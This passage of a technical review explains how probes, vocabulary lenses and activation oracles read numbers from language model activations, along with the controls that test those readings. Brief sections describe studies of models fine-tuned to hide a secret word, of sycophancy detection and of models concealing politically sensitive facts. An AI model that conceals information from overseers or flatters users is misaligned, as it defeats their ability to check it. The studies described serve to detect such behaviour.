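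Kadlčík and colleagues also checked whether the numbers the probe misreads cause the model's mistakes. The evidence from Llama 3 1B is mixed. Their additions used operands from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could appear. It occurs in about 0.4% of such pairs but in 4.6% of the model's errors. In subtraction, misread numbers occur in about 0.6% of the problems and only 0.4% of the errors. Adjusting the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern cut errors on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%.

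### Beyond the input embeddings

A number's embedding is the same wherever the number appears, but its activations also depend on the preceding text. In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (2025), since retitled *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues tested whether the wave pattern persists in activations. They collected about 700,000 passages from word problems, dated documents, medical codes and recipes, and replaced the numbers with random ones so that a probe couldn't use the context to guess, for example, that a recipe calls for only a few eggs.

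On 100 numbers not used in training, sinusoidal probes passed 90% accuracy for most combinations of model and layer, and 70% for all but three. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on bare sums, but probes trained on bare sums did much worse on ordinary text, so a probe's score on arithmetic prompts is a poor guide to its accuracy on a news article.

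Štefánik and colleagues then applied each probe to layers it was not trained on. Probes transferred well to nearby layers, and probes trained on all layers but one reached 95% to 100% on the missing layer, unless it was the first or last. This rules out that each probe had learned some quirk of its own layer. The transfer is not very surprising, though, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a number that enters in an early layer stays there. Štefánik and colleagues find that the residual stream is mainly responsible for keeping the pattern consistent across layers.

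When a number is split into several tokens, such as 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, a probe at the final 7 can recover 456 only from information that attention has carried to that position. Štefánik and colleagues' probes recovered the piece immediately before the current one 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly in numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth piece back.

All of these readings recover a number that is in the prompt. To read a calculated result instead, Štefánik and colleagues used a refined probe that learns the frequency, height and offset of its waves. It recovered the correct product of two numbers more than 80% of the time, and more often when the model went on to answer correctly. They suggest that a model's accuracy may depend on how well it maintains the wave pattern.

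The gap between right and wrong answers is weak support for this idea. If a model is about to write 84 where the answer is 85, its activation may contain regular waves for 84. A probe trained to recover the correct answer would fail on that activation just as it would on an irregular one. Comparing two operations gives more direct evidence. The waves in Llama 3 1B's final activations are visibly more regular for addition than for multiplication, which the model does less well.

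Whenever the model was wrong, Štefánik and colleagues also pushed activations towards the wave pattern expected for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division, but in effect it supplied the answer in a form that later layers could read. Their other experiment improved accuracy in four cases out of six without supplying the answer, by deleting single layers in which the readings tended to get worse.

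### Reading the steps in a number sequence

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, looked for a quantity that the prompt never states. They gave the model sequences of 29 numbers in which the steps from one number to the next eventually repeat. One sequence begins 403, 405, 400, with steps of +2 and −5, and the same steps return later at 436, 438, 433. The last number is 450. To continue the sequence, the model has to find the step that came at the same point in the first run of the pattern, which was −8 (from 417 to 409), and write 442.

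Llama's own score shows again how R² can mislead. Llama reached an R² of 0.9958 with a mean absolute error of 4.27. The sequences rise or fall in steps of 1 to 9, so always repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5. If the sequences were spread evenly over 0 to 999, this would also give an R² of 0.9996, higher than Llama's. Llama's R² and mean error together suggest that it is often exactly right and occasionally far off, but neither gives the share of exact answers.

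Chowdhury and colleagues trained linear probes to read the step at token 27 (the 409 in the example) and the last number at token 57. The probes could read the last number from the start, but less well after layer 8. They could read the step only after layer 7, with an R² above 0.8. If all the steps were equally common, an R² of 0.8 would mean errors with a standard deviation of about 2.5, and only about 16% of the readings would round to the right step.

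As controls, they trained probes to read each quantity from the other quantity's position. The step was unreadable at token 57, where R² was negative, and the last number was unreadable at token 27. They conclude that the model stores each quantity in a particular place.

The first control is useful but less decisive than it looks. Each probe had 4,096 weights and only 4,500 training examples. With so few examples per weight, least squares magnifies noise, and a probe fitted to pure noise would score an R² of roughly −10 on new data. A probe on token 57 could therefore score below zero even if the token carried a fair amount of information about the step. The second control could hardly have succeeded, because Llama passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and token 27 comes thirty tokens before the number. The plotted controls may also have been a different test, since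 a figure caption describes them as probes trained on shuffled labels.

Neither control shows whether the model had computed the step. By layer 7, attention may have brought the earlier number, 417, to the token 409. If both numbers can then be read linearly, a linear probe can do the subtraction itself. Chowdhury and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. They copied the activation at token 27 and the final token's query vectors, which determine which tokens it attends to, into a run in which every number was 100. From about layer 14, this raised the probability of 100 plus the step.

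### Which control rules out what

| Control | False conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|
| Numbers absent from training | The probe has found how activations vary with value, when it has only memorised which vector goes with which number |
| Random labels | The score reflects what the activations encode, when the probe could have learned any labels at all |
| An untrained model | The model learned to hold the number this way, when any network of the same design would do so |
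| Other token positions | The model keeps the number in this place, when it is just as readable elsewhere |
| Operands only | The model worked out the result, when the probe did |

The random-label control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were reading parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from an older language model called ELMo. For the control, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo had no reason to encode these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

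selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the network did nearly as well on random tags, its slightly higher score on real tags doesn't show that it is the better probe. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, correctly treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since the network's 97.3% may still come from real structure.

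This control is less informative for number probes tested on unseen numbers, because no probe can predict a random label for a number that was not in training. Kadlčík and colleagues fed their probes random vectors and shuffled embeddings, and exact accuracy was 0 with both. Accuracy well above chance would have meant that test numbers had leaked into training. The check therefore shows that the procedure was sound, but it is a poor measure of how flexible the probe is. Random labels are more informative when the test reuses values from training, as with single digits or Chowdhury and colleagues' steps, which take only 18 values.

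*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a problem with selectivity. The probe's score on random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained network, so that score doesn't depend only on the power of the probe. A trained model evidently makes words easier to tell apart, which helps a probe memorise the random tags and so lowers the model's selectivity.

Untrained networks are a useful control, especially for models such as Mistral that split numbers into digits. If 347 is held out of the probe's training data, the digits 3, 4 and 7 still appear there in other numbers. Even a network with random weights might pass those digits along well enough for a probe to recover them. In Llama 3, 347 is one token with its own vector, and nothing would make an untrained network give similar vectors to 347 and 348.

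Position can also be a shortcut for a probe that reads a running count of the items in a list. The count rises along the list, so a probe that detected only how far into the text it was would score well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a 2026 paper, controls for position in probes that separate successful from unsuccessful states. It shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which keeps position exactly as informative as before and turns everything else into noise. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control. For the running count, the equivalent would be to vary the text between items so that the same position goes with different counts.

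The operands-only control is the most important one for arithmetic, because even the simplest probe can add. If one set of weights u reads the first operand and another set v reads the second, then

(u + v) · h = u · h + v · h ≈ a + b

A linear probe can add, so it can return 85 from an activation that contains only 47 and 38. On a logarithmic scale, the same probe would multiply, because log a + log b = log ab. As a control, the researcher trains an identical probe on vectors that contain the operands but nothing the model has computed from them, such as the two input embeddings joined end to end. Sun and colleagues' early-layer probes, which could read the operands but not the sum, come close to this control.

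### Strong probes and weak probes

The worry that a probe does the work itself has led many researchers to prefer simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a quantity T and an activation R, meaning how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

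I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The information R carries about T is the difference between H(T), the uncertainty about T beforehand, and H(T | R), the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Any probe gives a lower bound on this information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and an activation encoding it.

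The argument is sound for their aim, but their next result shows why that aim doesn't suit arithmetic. Processing can't add information, so a model's activations can never contain more information about T than the input did. The prompt "47 + 38" already determines 85, so by this measure the activations contain the sum before the model has done any arithmetic, as would any exact copy of the prompt. Pimentel and colleagues also propose measuring the *gain*, the information in an activation beyond what some simpler baseline contains. If the baseline is the pair of operands, the gain for a sum is exactly zero, however well the model adds. They acknowledge that their result calls for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract, and for computed numbers, ease of extraction is the only thing left to measure.

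Simple probes can instead miss information that the model has. In Kadlčík and colleagues' tests, the sinusoidal probe could not tell OLMo 2 32B's numbers apart, but the model must be able to, since it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. With multi-token numbers, the tuned lens, a vocabulary lens with a trained correction for each layer, recovered earlier pieces of a number at best half the time, while Štefánik and colleagues' probe recovered the nearest piece 99% of the time. Their refined probe also missed some information. When trained on all but one of the days of the week or months of the year, it could place the missing one unless that was the first in the list. Reversing the list moved the failure from Monday and January to Sunday and December, so the fault lay in the probe.

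A probe's score shows how well one kind of function recovers the number on inputs like those in the test. A low score doesn't rule out that another kind of function could find it. Before crediting the model with a calculation, a researcher has to compare how well the same kind of probe does on the model's internal states and on its inputs. Suppose a probe reads the correct sum 95% of the time from a middle layer, while an identical probe with the same amount of training data manages 20% from the operands alone. The model has then made the sum easier to read, though it has not necessarily done the whole addition.

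## Can the model's own vocabulary show the numbers in its intermediate steps?

To follow a multi-step calculation such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with probes, a researcher would have to guess the intermediate numbers in advance and train a probe for each. A vocabulary lens scores every token in the model's vocabulary, so the intermediate result 21 can appear at the top of the list even if no one was looking for it. But the lens can miss a number that the model holds in a form very different from the one it uses to produce output.

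### Three stand-ins for the remaining layers

A lens takes an activation h from layer ℓ, replaces the later layers with something simple, and applies the model's own output step. The three common lenses differ only in what they replace those layers with.

| Lens | Formula | Stand-in for the remaining layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W_U norm(h)) | None |
| Tuned lens | softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)) | A linear map plus a constant, fitted to reproduce the model's output |
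| Jacobian lens (J-lens) | softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)) | The average effect of a small change in h on the final layer |

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same format as the last layer. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, where little remains to be added, but less so in earlier layers. In Yan's tests, for example, probes could read the sum several layers before it had the highest score in the model's own vocabulary.

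The tuned lens corrects for the change of format by learning a separate map for each layer. Each map is trained to match the model's final output. This makes the lens useful for predicting the answer early, but it hides the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. For example, if an activation holds the intermediate value 21 and the model's answer is 49, a map that shows 49 fits the training target better than one that shows 21.

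The J-lens gets its matrix from the model's internal sensitivities:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each entry of the activation at position t changes each entry of the final vector at position t′. E is the average over positions t, over t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text. The highest-scoring tokens are therefore those that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens.

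As a toy example of how the two lenses differ, suppose activations have only two entries, and the output weights are (0, 1) for the token "21" and (1, 0) for the token "cat". For the activation h = (1, 0), the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 1 and "21" a score of 0. But if the later layers on average swap the two entries, J_ℓ h is (0, 1), and the J-lens ranks "21" first. In real models, the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers but differ in earlier ones.

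Nobody fits the J-lens to sums and their answers, so it has no chance to learn addition from examples, as a trained probe might.

### What the average keeps

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found clear differences between the average and the individual matrices in four open models, and worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is

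‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1: ρ_τ measures how steady the effect is from one later token to the next, and ρ_c measures how similar it is across different texts. With invented values, a direction with a large effect of 3 but low consistency (ρ_τ = 0.5, ρ_c = 0.3) scores 0.45, less than the 0.81 for a direction with an effect of only 1 but 0.9 for both factors.

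This suggests that the J-lens suits some numbers better than others. A carry matters for just one digit, so the lens may show it only faintly even if the model depends on it. Ostrow and colleagues also propose variants of the lens that respond to information that changes quickly from token to token, and these might work better for carries and single digits.

The J-lens assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary. Adding up a few of these directions with positive weights can approximate an activation, and the J-space is the set of all such sums. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Most of what an activation contains, possibly including numbers, is therefore outside the J-space.

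### 21, then 42, then 49

In the clearest arithmetic example in *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The researchers tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at the last token of the prompt. They give depth on a scale from 0 to 100, regardless of the number of layers.

None of the three numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose through the ranking together and separated at a depth of about 71. The number 21 reached the top first, followed by 42 about eight points later and 49 in the last layers, which matches the order of the calculation. The gap between 21 and 42 is only about two of the 25 layers the researchers sampled.

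The shared rise in the earlier layers is weaker evidence than the order at the top, because many numbers might rise when a prompt looks like arithmetic, whether or not they belong to the calculation. Plotting a few unrelated numbers, such as 23 or 44, would show how much of the rise is specific to 21, 42 and 49.

Activation patching, the method of overwriting activations that Yan used on 152 + 271, supports the order at the top. Patches affected the calculation at the same depths where the lens showed the three values, so the sequence is unlikely to be an accident of the lens. But a patch that replaces a whole activation changes everything in it, so it is more direct evidence of where a step happens than of whether the step depends on the number 21.

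### Calculating while copying a sentence

In the example above, 49 was also the next token, so the lens might have been showing little more than the answer the model was about to output. In another experiment, the researchers separated the calculation from the output by asking Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently evaluating 3² − 2. They then applied the J-lens at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly".

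The earlier readable layers gave "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers gave "nine", which is 3², and then "seven", the result. In the last layers the top token became "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. Neither number was related to the text the model was writing.

In a third test, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the readings moved from "lines", "sentence" and "length" to "forty", with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty" also appearing.

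The researchers repeated these tests over many trials. An arithmetic trial counted as a success if the right number ranked first at any layer and any position. This rule is generous because it gives the number many chances to appear. But without an instruction to calculate, the success rate was about zero under the same rule, so chance can't explain the successes. With the instruction, the number appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, generally more often in larger models. Telling the model to ignore the task lowered the rate, but not to zero.

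The baseline shows that the number doesn't come from the copied sentence. It is weaker evidence that the model calculates because someone asked it to, since the researchers also found that mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it.

The near misses around "forty" are harder to interpret. The model may have only an approximate count, or it may have counted exactly 40 and the lens directions for 39 and 41 may be so similar to the one for 40 that all three score highly. One test would be to apply the lens where the number 40 is printed in the prompt. If 39 and 41 appear there too, the spread comes at least partly from the lens. Another test would be to rebuild the activation from a small set of lens directions, which usually gives a less repetitive list than plain ranking. Neighbours listed only because they resemble 40 should mostly drop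 out.

### Numbers that the list can miss or misrepresent

A lens can show only single tokens, so it can't show most decimals and large numbers whole. The same number can also appear as different tokens, so a search for "40" alone would have missed "forty" at the top of the list.

The list also doesn't show how its entries are related. If 21 and 2 both rank highly, the model could be about to multiply them, or 21 could be a result and 2 an operand in some other step. A single layer's list can't distinguish these cases, but the order in which numbers appear across layers helps, as in the 21, 42, 49 example.

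Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain the noise in the early layers by comparing the J-lens with the best possible linear prediction of y, the average of the final-layer vectors from the current position onwards. That prediction uses the matrix

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(y, h) measures how y and h vary together, and Cov(h) how the entries of h vary with one another. The average Jacobian equals W* exactly if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Even then an error remains, because no linear map can follow a curved function, and departures from the bell curve add a second error. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank towards the output, so the lens is least accurate in the earliest layers.

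Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This is evidence against the exact equality, but not against the finding that the error grows with distance from the output. The 21, 42, 49 example also suggests that the equality is only approximate in practice. The map that best predicts future output would tend to show 49 early, as the tuned lens does, but the J-lens showed 21 first.

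An early layer may hold numbers even when the lens can't read them. Sun and colleagues' probes could already read the operand digits at layer 5. The lens can also miss numbers in middle layers. Claude can break lines at about the right width while no number appears in the lens. The lens directions for number words may also poorly match how the model represents numbers, which is one possible reason why swapping them often fails to change the answer.

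### Carries in Olmo 3 7B

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied the J-lens to the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B Instruct on sums in which every carry is known. The model wrote out its working in lines such as "9 + 1 (carry) = 10". Dalton compared versions saved after three successive stages of training: learning from example answers (SFT), learning from preferences between answers (DPO), and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (Full).

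The J-lens had been computed for the base model, from which all three versions were derived. Dalton could therefore convert its result into token ranks with the output step of either the base model or the version under study. The table gives the median rank of the correct number at layer 23 across 30 lines in which the model adds a carry.

| Place of the reading | Output step | SFT | DPO | Full |
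|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the carry | Version's own | 1,136 | 33,643 | 49,591 |
| Just before the carry | Base model's | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Just before the result | Version's own | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Just before the result | Base model's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the Full version, changing only the output step moves the carry's median rank from about 50,000 to 2, even though the activations are the same. A researcher who saw only the first rank would conclude that the carry was missing. Dalton attributes the gap to a mismatch between a lens made for the base model and an output step altered by later training. The problem affects the carry far more than the result, so a lens that works at one place may not work at another. The 30 lines are also not typical, because Dalton chose lines that strongly influenced the model's later predictions.

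A rank also doesn't show how much probability the lens assigns to a number. In the line "8 + 1 (carry) = 9", the top token just before the 1 was the word "carry", with a lens probability of only 0.074, while the number 1 ranked 82nd, with 0.00056. Just before the result, the top token was 9, with a much higher probability of 0.848. These probabilities are shares of the lens's own scores, so 0.848 doesn't mean there is an 85% chance that the model represents a 9 internally.

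Just before the result in another line, "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the lens gave the wrong number, 14, a higher probability than 15 in every version.

| Version | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.368 | 0.075 |
| SFT | 0.101 | 0.035 |
| DPO | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| Full | 0.030 | 0.012 |

The number 14 is the subtotal 6 + 8, before the carry. It may be a real intermediate step that later layers correct, as when 42 replaced 21 in Claude. But Dalton supplied the written line to each version, so the 15 that follows doesn't prove that each version would have produced 15 itself. Dalton concludes that the readings are best treated as descriptions of "candidate" content, not as measurements of what the model will write next or evidence that it uses the number.

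When the model writes out its working, the carry often appears in the text a line earlier, as in "write down 0, carry over 1", so a correct reading may recover nearby text rather than a calculation. The model does seem to depend on that text. When Dalton blocked the Full version from attending to both the line that established a carry and the line that applied it, the share of exact answers fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Blocking random pairs of lines lowered it only to 78.6%.

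Probes could read the carry, but attempts to change it inside the model mostly failed. Dalton used a method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems. On 64 pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases in the Full version and 1.6% in SFT. Overwriting activations at layer 27 never produced the predicted answer. The methods may have targeted the wrong place, so these failures don't show that the model doesn't use the carry. However, the lens readings lack the kind of support that patching gave to 21, 42 and 49.

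### Numbers longer than one token

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend the lens to whole phrases. In their main example, Llama-3.1-8B has to infer "black hole" in order to name the event horizon. The J-lens shows only the fragment "black", at rank 8. Their method, the Concept Lens, works in two stages:

1. It takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first words. The model then completes each of them, with the original prompt as context, which gives a set of candidate phrases.
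2. It inserts each candidate into a fixed text that continues with an unrelated fact about Paris. The activations from that continuation, minus their usual background, give a vector for the candidate. The method ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors align with the activation under study.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts and five models. On average, the target phrase reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant designed to be more faithful in early layers. An older method with a fixed list of phrases reached 21.7%. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, so most failures came from the first stage, which finds the candidates.

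Long numbers would make that stage harder. The word "black" in a text about gravity has few sensible completions, and given the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time. Llama 3.1's first token for 1234567 is 123, which doesn't help predict the remaining digits. The model could find them by redoing the calculation from the prompt, but the candidate would then come from this second calculation and not from the activation.

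The second stage would have to distinguish 1234567 from 1234568. Gong and colleagues have encouraging evidence that their vectors for similar items can be told apart. They split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and matched each resulting vector to the right word at least 98% of the time. But those words differ in meaning much more than two neighbouring numbers do.

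Phrases can also add information that a number lacks. Qwen3-14B answered 6 to two counting problems. The Concept Lens ranked "combinations formula" highly for one and "permutations without repetition" highly for the other, a difference that a reading of 6 would not have shown.

### Models that reason in vectors

Removing the strongest J-space content from Sonnet 4.5 hurt its performance on maths word problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

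CODI, a training method that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, has the model do its intermediate steps internally. The model feeds a vector from its last layer back in as its next input instead of writing a step, and it writes only the answer. Shen and colleagues converted these vectors into vocabulary scores and reported finding intermediate results among the top tokens.

These vectors are in one way easier to read than the activations above, because they come from the last layer, where the model's output step needs no correction. But the model doesn't write a token at these points, so there is no written number to compare with the reading. If 21 tops the list while the model works on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, one check is to change the 4 to 5 and see whether 22 replaces 21. Another is to insert the vector from the changed problem into the original run and see whether the answer changes from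 49 to 51.

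## Can a second language model say what number an activation holds?

A language model that answers questions about activations isn't limited to one quantity, as a probe is, or to single tokens, as a lens is. It can write 1234567 in full, and a user can ask it for a running total and then a date. But it will also write a number when it has read nothing from the activation. Even a correct number may not come from the activation, since the model can do arithmetic itself.

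### From LatentQA to activation oracles

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the basic method in 2024 and called the task LatentQA. They gave the target model a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and stored its activations. An off-the-shelf commercial model wrote the prompts, along with questions and answers about them, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A typical question was "What is the assistant's tone?" Pan and colleagues then trained a second model to answer the questions correctly from the activations. Earlier methods such as Patchscopes had inserted activations into a language model without training it to read them.

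Karvonen and colleagues kept this approach but trained on a wider range of tasks. Their activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of added weights, and training changes only those. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question. At each placeholder, an activation v from the target model modifies the oracle's own activation h:

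h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 10), then h′ = (3, 9). The result is the same for v = (0, 20), so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. This should preserve information about numbers, because changing a number encoded along a line or circle within an activation also changes the activation's direction.

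The oracle was trained on about a million examples. About 400,000 were either questions from LatentQA about a chatbot's standing instructions or yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other 600,000, the oracle received 1 to 20 neighbouring activations from ordinary text and had to write up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them. None of these tasks required the oracle to give the result of a calculation, except where a sum happened to occur in the text.

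The oracles did best at finding things that fine-tuning had put into a model. In one test, they were applied to 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It couldn't have copied the word from the prompt, which didn't contain it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later repeated the oracle training on Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting oracle scored between 84% and 93% on three kinds of yes-or-no question that its training hadn't covered, where guessing would give 50%.

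An exact number is harder to get right than a common word or a yes-or-no answer. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracle often guesses wrong. It was not trained to express doubt, so it tends to answer even when its confidence is low.

### The arithmetic test

In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the published oracle for Qwen 3 32B on arithmetic. They gave the target model nested expressions, one of which begins "((87 - (38 - −68))", and made it answer without written reasoning. They took activations from layer 32 of 64 before the model had written any of its answer, using either the whole prompt or only the formatting tokens that open the model's reply. They asked the oracle whether the model was about to produce a number and what it was planning to answer.

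| Correct answer | Reply to "About to produce a number?" | Reply to "Planning to answer?" |
|---|---|---|
| −8369 | 10 | 12 |
| 909 | 10 | 12 |
| 2408 | 10 | 123456789 |
| 138 | 10 | None listed |

The oracle kept giving the same numbers even for 1 + 1. These replies are worthless as readings, because a reply that stays at 10 while the answer goes from −8369 to 2408 carries no information about it. It is less clear why the oracle failed.

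The target model, Qwen, may not have computed the correct answers. Such expressions are hard to evaluate without written steps, and the table lists the correct answers, not the ones that Qwen went on to write. If Qwen never computed −8369, no interpreter could have found it. Qwen models also write numbers one digit at a time, so the first token of −8369 is only a minus sign, and the model may not have worked out the digits by then. Neither explanation accounts for the failure on 1 + 1, which is easy to evaluate and has a one-digit answer.

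The layer may have been a poor choice. Yan's experiments showed that in Llama-3-8B the answer moves to the last position about halfway through the network, the same depth from which this test took its activations. The best depth also varies between models. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, trained an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B and tried it on the secret-word game at several depths. It named the word 6% of the time from the halfway layer and 41% of the time from the layer three quarters of the way through.

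The oracle may also have had some information about the answer that it didn't write. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that it may be consistently biased towards 10 while still ranking the right number high among its candidates, but they did not rigorously test this.

Torrielli and colleagues found this with secret words, which is good reason to think it could also happen with numbers. They let each oracle write freely, but they also computed the probability it gave to each of the 20 possible words and took the most probable one.

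| Target model | Correct when writing freely | Correct when choosing among 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Random guessing among the 20 words would be right 5% of the time. Almost every wrong free answer was outside the list, often a generic word like "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the right word was still the most probable of the 20. In arithmetic, "10" could be a similar generic answer, although picking from 20 known words is much easier than finding a number in an open range.

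Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help. On Gemma-2-9B, it gave its confidence as 100 on nearly every sample, right or wrong.

The arithmetic test therefore shows that this oracle's written number can't be trusted as a reading. The activations may still have contained the answer, and the oracle may even have detected it without writing it correctly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws the same distinction between what an activation represents and what an oracle can state.

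### Copying the prompt

Even when an oracle gives a correct number, it may only have recovered nearby text. Oracles are especially prone to this text inversion because they practise writing out neighbouring tokens in more than half of their training examples.

Text inversion, which means rebuilding the input text from activations, can account for much of these methods' apparent success. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this with the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. It answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, while a model trained on LatentQA answered 79% correctly from the activations. Across six kinds of question, the LatentQA model averaged 64%, and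 so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the original text. Earlier work had used these questions to show that such methods read activations, but a model could answer them just as well from the text alone.

To test an oracle for text inversion, a researcher can keep the probed tokens the same while changing the model's internal state. Jakkli and colleagues did this with 25 pairs of problems. One version of each problem was complete, for example giving a swimming pool's length of 25 metres and width of 10 metres. The other left out something the model needed, for example giving only the pool's area of 250 square metres. They picked 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

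| Problem | Probed phrase | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete run | 57% |

In the first and last rows, the tokens are identical but the problems behind them differ. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly named what was missing. The wording of the phrases seems to have produced the 78% in the middle row, because the difference vanished once the wording was the same. Without that comparison, the 78% would have looked like a modest success.

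This result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The researchers didn't use a probe to show that the activations at those 54 phrases contain the missing information, so the oracle may have had nothing to find. A yes-or-no verdict also hides small changes in the oracle's scores. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that the original oracle was right only 50% of the time at detecting sycophancy, meaning answers bent towards what the user wants, because it defaulted to "no". But when they compared its scores for "yes" and "no" on one sycophantic and one honest case, it leaned further towards "yes" on the sycophantic one 83% of the time.

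Jakkli and colleagues also tried the test on an arithmetic problem. In one run the model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in an edited run it checked the last digit instead. The probed tokens were the same in both. The oracle's description changed correctly, from algebraic identities to digits, but the words "units digit" appeared in the edited text just before the probed tokens. The oracle updated correctly in 8 of the 15 edited cases, and in all 8 it restated a word from just before the probed tokens.

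A version of this test for numbers could use the phrase "The result is" after 47 + 38 in one run and after 47 + 48 in another. An oracle that only reconstructs the phrase can't answer 85 for the first run and 95 for the second. But the activations at that phrase also carry information from earlier tokens, so an oracle could pass by recovering the operands and adding them itself.

### Answering from the oracle's own knowledge

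An oracle is a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer a question without using the activations. The simplest way to check for this is to remove them, as Jakkli and colleagues did while studying Chinese models that conceal facts about politically sensitive events. They asked the oracle three questions on each of three topics. It detected the censorship 5 times out of 9 with activations and 7 times out of 9 without them. Nine questions are too few to conclude that activations make the oracle worse. The oracle for Qwen is itself a version of Qwen, so it has learned the same facts, and its extra training seems to have made it less likely to hide them.

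The secret-word game is much harder to win without reading the activations. As Torrielli and colleagues point out, an oracle without them would see the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in twenty. All four of their oracles did better than that, so they were getting some information from the activations.

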